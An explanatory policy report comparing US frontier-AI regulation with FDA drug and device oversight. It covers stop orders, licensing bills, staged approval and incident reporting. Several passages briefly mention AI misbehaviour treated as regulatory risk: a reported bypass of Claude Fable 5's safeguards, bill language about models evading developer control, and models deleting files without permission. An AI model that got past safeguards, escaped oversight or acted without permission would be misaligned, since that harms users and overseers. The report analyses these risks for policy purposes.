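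In the order's opening rationale, Trump attributes America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". He accepts that advanced models raise new national security considerations, and wants the government to address them by working with companies to protect computer systems. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

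Giving defenders a new model a month early is a reasonable plan if the danger is that the model is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can repair some of those flaws before attackers find them, and nobody has to forbid the release. The head start is much less useful if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because a month is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

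The order does very little to prevent a model's release. Its classified tests identify capable models but set no safety standard for them to meet. Once the government's 30 days run out, the developer can release the model regardless of what officials found. The order also creates no legal rights that a company could enforce against the government. Such a clause is routine in executive orders and seems harmless if the process really is voluntary.

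The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. The order does not promise that the government won't block a model, because agencies kept whatever powers they had under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### How export controls stopped Claude Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could not enforce the order customer by customer and disabled both models for everyone that evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to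 consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic later explained that the government had issued the directive after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Less than three weeks after the directive, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Fable 5 would return gradually, and Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to American organisations while it worked with the government on access for others. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards, which redirected more requests to weaker models.

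This was formally an export rule, but it worked as a stop order because Anthropic had needed no licence to release the models, and they would have stayed available if the government had done nothing. In a well-designed stop-order system, the government would then have had to justify the order against a known standard. Here there was no public standard, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to make its models available again.

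The FDA was in a similar position in 1937, when it had to use a labelling rule to seize the sulfanilamide elixir. Officials who lack the power they need may use one that Congress wrote for another purpose. This sometimes works, but the power fits the problem badly. If people could bypass Fable's safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, it could have obeyed the directive in full and still left American citizens in the United States able to exploit the flaw.

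OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to. The delay was voluntary in that no law required OpenAI to agree. However, after 12 June any developer that received such a request knew the government could find a way to stop a model. A request from an official with that power is hard to tell apart from an order, and a company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal.

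### Why informal review might be worse than a licence

Juan Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI. He expects that large companies would gain influence over a regulator with a veto, and that the regulator would punish firms the government disliked. He considers the second danger especially serious for a product that people use to express themselves. But in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that the informal system may be worse than the formal one.

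Londoño's argument depends on the constraints that come with formal power. When Congress creates a licensing agency, it also sets out what the agency may do. The agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons, and let companies and scientists challenge them, and Congress can question its officials. Companies therefore have some idea of what to expect and a way to fight a bad decision. Under the White House's approach, the government could keep a model off the market without accepting any of these constraints. Londoño points out that nobody outside the process knew what had made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

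He supports this with details of the Fable case. Anthropic says it had worked with government officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. The government then gave verbal evidence to justify the controls but no report of an expert evaluation. The public learned of the alleged bypass only from the press. Neither Anthropic nor the rest of the industry had expected the government to use export controls in this way.

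Londoño also claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this because Anthropic, by its own account, had taken part in testing. The case instead suggests that a company can cooperate, receive assurances and still lose its product overnight. This is arguably worse for the voluntary system because it gives developers less reason to cooperate.

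His comparison is also a little generous to formal licensing, because it sets the White House's process as it worked in practice against a licensing process that follows its own rules. Yet he says that the FDA has imposed extra reviews for political reasons. The export controls stopped two models for less than three weeks, while a licensing law would delay every model it covered, including the harmless ones. A developer might reasonably prefer a small risk of arbitrary treatment to a guaranteed delay. The public's interest is different, since an informal process that nobody can inspect might let dangerous models through as easily as it blocks safe ones.

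The need for speed and secrecy does not explain why Anthropic had no formal way to contest the decision. Emergencies leave no time for hearings, but the government can act first and justify itself afterwards. Publishing the details of a bypass would help attackers, but the government can share them with a company and a court without making them public.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes the due-process argument without taking a side on whether Fable was dangerous. It argues that even if the controls were justified, the government was apparently caught by surprise, relied on improvised and possibly questionable legal authority, and gave the company no due process. It wants legislation to fix this as soon as possible. This version of the due-process argument seems stronger because it should also persuade people who think the government was right to act.

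The informal system seems to have continued after the summer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treated approval before release as the administration's current de facto approach. ARI and Hashim support stronger regulation and Londoño is wary of it, so their agreement on the facts makes the account somewhat more credible.

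### The September commitment

In September the administration obtained written promises from six developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The document they signed, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, contained four commitments but set no dates. The dates were added in December, after the companies met with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

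*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the steps each company is to take. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

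These promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the audit took years. The commitment also does not change how decisions about releasing particular models are made. It covers how a company manages its work, so it is closer to OSHA regulation than to FDA regulation, but OSHA can fine employers who ignore its rules, and the administration has no such power here. The informal influence it showed in June may still be enough to make the companies keep to the dates.

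### A stop order with rules

Some developers have asked for a law. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same day Trump signed his order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders that week, and that two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, were circulating their own draft bill. During the Fable dispute, Anthropic said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic therefore accepted in principle that the government could stop its models, but objected to the way the government had done so.

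The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, shows what such a process could look like. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require a licence.

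The definition is demanding. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
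- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how an order would work. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and what would end it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then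 go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

The Commerce Department could probably have stopped Fable under this bill as quickly as it did in June. The actual controls lasted less than half as long as a provisional order would. But the department would have had to explain the danger and what Anthropic needed to do about it, and to defend its reasons if Anthropic asked for a hearing. The Amazon researchers' report might not have been enough at that point. It described a way past the safeguards, but the Secretary would also have needed evidence that the model itself could contribute to a disaster on the scale the definition describes.

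Unlike OSHA, the Secretary could act without going to court first. A developer that broke an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, far more than OSHA's fines.

A stop order can only work if someone notices the danger in time, so the July bill relies on independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators licensed by the government. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. To count as very large, a developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Developers below that size could still receive a stop order if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but they would not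 have to hire an evaluator.

The evaluator would apply a lower standard than the Secretary. It would ask whether the developer had reduced a model's risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them, which is close to the FDA's test for drugs. If the developer had not, but no disaster was imminent, the emergency power would not apply, and the evaluator's procedures would have to include corrective action. A model could therefore fail a test like the FDA's and stay on the market while its developer worked on the problem.

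The bill addresses some of the difficulties of defining a product. Its compute threshold counts the developer's fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, so a developer could not avoid it by shifting compute out of pretraining. The bill also treats some changes to a model's use, such as a new fine-tuning service, a significant new feature or the release of its weights, as "substantial modifications" when they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But officials could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, as past efficiency gains suggest they will, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

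The July text also makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have protected Anthropic from export controls on those grounds, although officials could still have cited another concern, such as espionage. Exclusivity gives developers certainty, but a due-process law that includes it can leave the government with fewer options than before against a danger lawmakers did not foresee. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made this complaint about a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers in October. He considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Whether this counts against a bill depends partly on how much one trusts officials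 to improvise well.

### The bills of late 2026

By early December Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. On the same day three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

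| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | The regulator's approval | To meet government safety standards, and no block from the Commerce Secretary | No approval and no binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
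| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage in early December | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Revision of a bill introduced in July |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. Under it, a developer could not release a model while the regulator had unresolved doubts about it. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, Londoño's argument gives even people who dislike licensing a reason to prefer the bill to the present system, provided the bill includes the public standards and appeals that he says are missing.

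Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write standards, and its own evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment. The Secretary could then issue a stop order to block a model that still seemed unacceptably dangerous. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, which places at least part of the burden of proof on them. Sara Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

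The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban AI research that no human takes part in. Drug licences and stop orders do not normally cover such matters, and the FDA has no comparable power to tell a drug company to discover medicines more slowly. The provision is aimed at a danger that could arise inside a company before there is any product to approve.

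The choice between government testers and private evaluators is partly about independence. A company that hires its own evaluator will be tempted to look for a lenient one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to counter this by requiring evaluators to show that they were independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This penalty gives evaluators a good reason to report any doubts, but it works less well for rare disasters, because a lenient evaluator could operate for years before anything exposed it. Government testers don't depend on the company for their income, but the government would have to recruit people whom developers also want to hire.

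Trahan's revision kept the outside evaluators but changed the bill's treatment of the states. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. According to Transformer's *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the revised bill sets a federal minimum that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December. The change could matter soon in California, where a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended in November that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders.

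Of the three arrangements, the stop order seems to have the widest political support. It appears in all the main bills, and Senate negotiators included a power to block unsafe models, alongside a duty of care, in a September draft (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). This support is understandable, since a stop order places no burden on a developer whose models never cause alarm. However, a stop order is issued after the danger has appeared, and it does little about a model whose weights are already public.

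None of these bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January, the government would have little power under it beyond issuing these stop orders until the summer of 2028.

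## Staged and conditional approval of medical AI

The FDA first authorised a medical device containing AI in 1995. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of these products do one narrow job, such as marking possible tumours on a scan, so they are much easier to judge than a frontier model. But the FDA has had to work out how to approve a product whose maker keeps changing its software.

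### How the FDA clears AI by comparison

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Of these, 668 had taken the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with a device already on sale. A randomised trial was reported for only six of the 691.

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software in which large language models talk to patients. A doctor enters a treatment plan, with a starting dose and rules for adjusting it. The patient then reports blood sugar readings by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app gives the next dose. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

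UpDoc's maker compared it with d-Nav, an older app that also calculates insulin doses but takes its readings from a keypad or a glucose meter. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the same intended use, users and settings for both. The maker tested the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely. It did no clinical testing, according to the summary accompanying the clearance letter (FDA, 2025).

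This was reasonable for the dose calculation, which closely resembles d-Nav's. It is less convincing for the conversation, because d-Nav had no conversational feature. If the app mistakes "a hundred and fifteen" for "a hundred and fifty", the algorithm will work correctly but calculate a dose for the wrong reading. Evidence about d-Nav could not cover such errors, though the usability tests may have.

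d-Nav had itself come to market on the 510(k) route, so it too relied on a comparison with something older. The FDA files both apps under a regulation called "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a category named after devices that estimate normal lung function. Each newcomer has to resemble its own predicate, and nobody has to compare it with the devices further back.

Small differences between successive versions can add up. To use invented numbers, suppose a scan-reading program finds 95 percent of tumours in a trial on patients, and the regulator accepts any successor that finds at most 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate. After five successors that each use the full allowance, the newest program finds 85 percent. Software often improves from one version to the next, but the only trial tested the first program, so it can't show whether the newest one is better or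 worse.

Comparison can also obscure what is new about a product. In June 2026, six months after the FDA cleared UpDoc, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. UpDoc's maker did not publicise the clearance until late that month.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's device rules assume that a device stays largely the same after the agency evaluates it. A maker that wants to change it significantly generally has to apply again, which is a heavy burden for software that might improve every month. In 2019 the agency proposed the **predetermined change control plan**, which describes the changes a maker intends to make and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it accepts both, the maker can make the planned changes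 without applying again.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress authorised them in 2022. The agency finished its guidance for AI devices in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers what a plan must include and when a change still needs a new application.

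UpDoc has one of these plans. Suppose its maker wants the app to give patients their instructions in Spanish. The plan lists this change, so the company can make it without another FDA review once the new version passes every automated test and clinical experts have reviewed the change. The company must also tell users about it.

Suppose the company wants the language model to choose the dose. The plan does not cover this change, since it requires every update to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same information always produces the same dose. The company would almost certainly have to return to the FDA, because the change could significantly affect the app's safety. The company first decides for itself whether a change needs a new application, but it breaks the law if one is needed and it sells the changed device without filing it.

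The plan covers translations and screen layouts. According to the FDA, it also lets the company raise the maximum dose that a doctor can set and add features that adjust insulin for the carbohydrates in a meal. Presumably the agency allowed these dosing changes because testers can check a fixed rule against the right answer. The published list of permitted changes doesn't mention replacing the language model, which has no such rule to check.

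### How much patient evidence lies behind clearance

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues counted the trials behind all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They searched the FDA's summary pages for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and a database of medical papers for published results. They then checked what each trial had set out to measure.

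| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial follows patients forward from the start of the study, whereas a retrospective one uses existing records. The study's breakdown classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective, so even the second row is slightly too high. A trial's main measure counted as a patient outcome only if it was something like death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Twenty-eight of the 34 trials measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

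These figures are good evidence that a hospital can't tell from FDA clearance alone whether a device will make its patients healthier. A program can find more tumours without saving lives, for example if the extra tumours would never have caused harm or if doctors ignore its warnings.

The study does not show that the other 1,354 devices are unsafe, or that nobody tested them on medical data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6 percent of the devices it examined reported a retrospective analysis of clinical data, and 8.6 percent reported a formal trial. The remaining 22.8 percent reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate device. Accuracy may be all that matters for a tool that measures the angle of a bone. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk, so their total combines such tools with ones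 that guide treatment.

Their search probably missed some trials too. They acknowledge that they could not see companies' private studies and did not look systematically for unregistered ones. They cite a large randomised Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, yet their breakdown contains no single-country trial from outside the United States. They also did not compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so the lack of outcome trials may be a feature of the 510(k) route in general.

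Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the shortage of trials mainly on incentives. Investors reward a start-up for clearance, and insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients. Software also changes so fast that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. They propose collecting evidence in stages: tests on existing data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial with at least 2,000 patients afterwards. An analysis they cite linked 6 percent of 950 AI devices to recalls, and nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance, which gives some support for close attention early on.

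### Examining generative AI like a doctor

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's page for it, the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need.

The FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but according to the paper, the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This problem also affects frontier models. Medical schools face a similar one, since no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so they test students' general competence and then supervise their practice. The FDA is considering a comparable approach for AI.

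A device would first take standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes ten elements of this benchmarking. They include recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, staying within the intended task when a user tries to manipulate the device, and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. Excessive caution, such as sending every user to hospital, would also count as a failure.

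The maker would then have to confirm that the device worked in realistic conditions. It might test the device on past cases, or in a real clinic with the output hidden from the people providing care. It might also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers, or run a prospective study. The FDA would ask for stronger evidence when a device acted more independently or its mistakes could do more harm. The agency also suggests comparing some devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

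Exams are a better test of human doctors than of AI models. People who can answer hard medical questions rarely fail at simple ones, so an examiner can infer a lot from a small sample of questions. AI models have less predictable gaps, so a good score is weaker evidence of how they will do on questions outside the test.

The FDA would apply these tests to the finished device, not to the underlying **foundation model**, a general model that other companies build products on. WSGR, a law firm, points out that instructions, safeguards and the user interface can all change how the same model performs. A foundation model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it, which device makers could then cite with permission. Filing it would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA also asks what a device maker should do when its supplier updates the model. UpDoc's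 published plan does not address this.

The paper's boldest idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks this monitoring may require new legal powers. The FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but, in the experience of Lenz's firm, has been reluctant to make them. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October, and Covington thinks formal policy could still be years away.

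### Use first, full authorisation later

The FDA is trying out a version of this trade in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). The pilot covers digital health devices, only some of which use generative AI. The agency agrees not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while Medicare patients with chronic conditions use a company's device under a particular payment scheme. In return, the company must collect and report data on how the device performs. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses.

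The FDA chose the first participant in July 2026 and plans to select up to about ten in each of four clinical areas. By 21 August it had chosen four, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to patients with significant depression or anxiety. Companies must later apply for authorisation in the normal way. Until then they can ask the FDA not to enforce its informed consent rules, as the law firm McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* explains. That is a substantial concession for a product whose benefits the agency hasn't assessed, though the cap on participants limits the risk.

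A British commission has proposed a more formal system, in which a new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would receive fuller authorisation only after it had proved safe and performed well in practice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and devices, set up the commission in 2025. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this staged approach to the L-plates that learner drivers display on their cars in Britain.

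The first users would be hospitals and other providers that could show they were ready to supervise AI. In March the commissioners discussed accrediting such providers, according to the MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026). The final report also recommends continuous monitoring, a way for makers to get changes authorised in advance, and fines for companies that break the rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. These proposals are advisory, and the government has promised a separate response.

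Under the British proposal, the regulator would give a company limited authorisation from the start, with conditions specific to the product. TEMPO participants have only the FDA's statement that it won't enforce some of its rules. The British version seems the better model for a permanent system, but it depends on providers having enough skilled staff to notice when something goes wrong. This is "the real test", according to Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner.

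### A staged licence for frontier models

Staged release could be a compromise between the licences and stop orders in the American bills. A regulator might approve a frontier model for a few thousand users on weaker evidence than it would require for millions. It would then allow wider release if the developer showed that the model had behaved well.

The early access for trusted partners in President Trump's June 2026 order resembles a first stage. Under a staged licence, however, the developer could not release the model generally until the regulator accepted the evidence.

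A small first release of a frontier model should reveal faults that appear in ordinary work, such as deleting files without permission. It would reveal much less about deliberate misuse, because the first users would be vetted companies and researchers. The first patients to use a diabetes app are probably similar to later patients, but the people most likely to misuse a frontier model would get access only after its wide release. The regulator would still need skilled testers to imitate them during the first stage.

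Change control plans would also help, but only to a degree. UpDoc's maker can check an update by confirming that the same readings still produce the same dose, but a frontier developer has no single output to hold constant. Training that makes a model better at repairing software will probably also make it better at finding flaws to exploit. The developer could agree to repeat a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities after each update, and to return to the regulator if any score crossed a set threshold. This is closer to the FDA's idea of repeated benchmarking than to UpDoc's plan.

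A regulator could also make approval lapse unless the developer supplied further data. This would address a weakness in drug regulation, where companies often leave promised studies unfinished after approval. A company whose study was late would have to stop selling its product, and officials would not have to prove that the product was dangerous.

Officials might still hesitate to let a popular model's approval lapse, because hospitals and businesses could depend on it by then. Developers also replace frontier models so quickly that a model might be obsolete before its data was due. The regulator could address this by refusing to approve a developer's next model until the developer had reported on the last one. Expiry would achieve little for open-weight models, because people could keep running downloaded copies.

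The hardest part would be deciding what evidence should move a model to the next stage. A regulator can check how often a diabetes app's users have dangerously low blood sugar. A frontier model has no single intended use, so it has no equivalent outcome to measure, and a good record in tutoring is weak evidence of what the model might do for a chemist. The FDA avoids this problem because, in the discussion paper's words, it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted by Innolitics). A frontier regulator would have to judge the general model itself.

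A regulator might do better to stage access to particular abilities. For example, everyone could use a new model for ordinary programming, while only vetted security teams could use it to search for flaws in other people's software. The regulator could measure how often outsiders got past the restriction and how quickly the developer noticed, then widen access if the results were good. Each stage would then have a definite test, but only if the developer's safeguards could reliably keep an ability away from most users. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported for Claude Fable 5 is a reason to doubt that they could.

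## Incident reporting after release

Staged approval depends on evidence about how a product behaves in use. The FDA has decades of practice at **post-market surveillance**, which means collecting and analyzing evidence of a product's harms once it is in use. Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee called for an adverse event reporting system for AI, with the FDA's as a reference point. California already requires frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. These state laws adopt reporting, the first step of the FDA's system, but leave out most of the later steps.

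### From one patient's harm to a warning label

Suppose a woman's liver fails two months after she starts taking a new drug. She or her doctor can tell the FDA, but neither has to. If the manufacturer hears of the case, it must report it to the FDA, within 15 days if the event is serious and the drug's label does not mention it. FDA rules cover any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", because a doctor who sees one patient can rarely tell whether the drug was to blame.

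Staff then code the report by translating its wording into standard terms from a medical dictionary. Otherwise, if one doctor wrote "acute hepatic failure" and another wrote "liver stopped working", a computer would count these as two different events. The coded report joins the FDA's adverse event database, long known as FAERS, which takes in roughly two million reports a year. Software searches the database for drugs reported unusually often with a particular harm, a pattern the FDA calls a signal.

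Reviewers read the individual reports behind a signal. They remove duplicates, check whether the patients had another liver disease, and look for people who recovered when they stopped the drug and fell ill again when they restarted it. If they still suspect the drug, the agency can look for the same pattern in insurance claims and medical records, or require the company to run a study. It may then change the label, restrict who can prescribe the drug, or take it off the market. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the power to withdraw a drug makes the original approval reversible in practice.

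### How the database produces a signal

Some patients on almost any widely used drug will have liver failure for unrelated reasons, so a raw count of reports means little. A common remedy is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a harm with the same share for all other drugs. With invented numbers for the new drug:

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
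|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 99,800 | 100,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Here that is 30/1,000 divided by 200/100,000, or 0.03 divided by 0.002, which gives 15. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely at a drug when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more reports, and a simple statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, and this drug would easily meet all three conditions.

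The 1,000 in the calculation is the number of reports, and the calculation does not include the number of patients, so the ratio of 15 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure 15 times as likely. The ratio would be 15 whether 10,000 or 10 million people took the drug. Thirty cases among 10,000 people would be about one in 333, which is alarming, but 30 cases among 10 million would be about one in 333,000.

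The ratio can also change when the danger has not. If doctors sent in another 1,000 reports about the new drug, all for a mild rash, the ratio would fall from 15 to 7.5. A newspaper story about liver failure could raise it by prompting people to report old cases. The ratio therefore helps investigators decide where to look, but they still have to find out what is happening.

### What reports miss

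Doctors and patients do not report most of the harm they see from drugs. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported. The unreported share varies with the drug, the harm and the amount of publicity, so the FDA cannot estimate the true total by multiplying the number of reports by a constant.

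Doctors are especially unlikely to report a harm that looks like ordinary illness, as the case of Vioxx shows. Merck began selling this arthritis painkiller in 1999. The next year, a trial with about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question, and the FDA added the findings to the label in 2002. In 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on Vioxx as among those on a placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug.

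Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Trials exposed the danger because they had comparison groups.

Experts still dispute how many people Vioxx harmed. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Such an estimate multiplies how much people used the drug, how often similar people develop heart disease without it, and the extra risk found in studies. Suppose patients took a drug for 10 million person-years, and 1 percent of them would have developed heart disease each year anyway. If the drug raises the risk by 50 percent, it causes 50,000 extra cases, and if it raises the risk by 30 percent, it causes 30,000. The background rate is also uncertain, because patients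 in trials differ from ordinary users. Merck rejected Graham's conclusions and senior FDA officials criticised his methods, but nobody could have produced a better figure from the adverse event reports.

It is sensible to require studies after approval, and Congress strengthened the FDA's power to do so in 2007. But companies often leave these studies unfinished. For drugs approved in 2008, they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments after five years. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more time, but doctors prescribed the drugs for those five years without the results.

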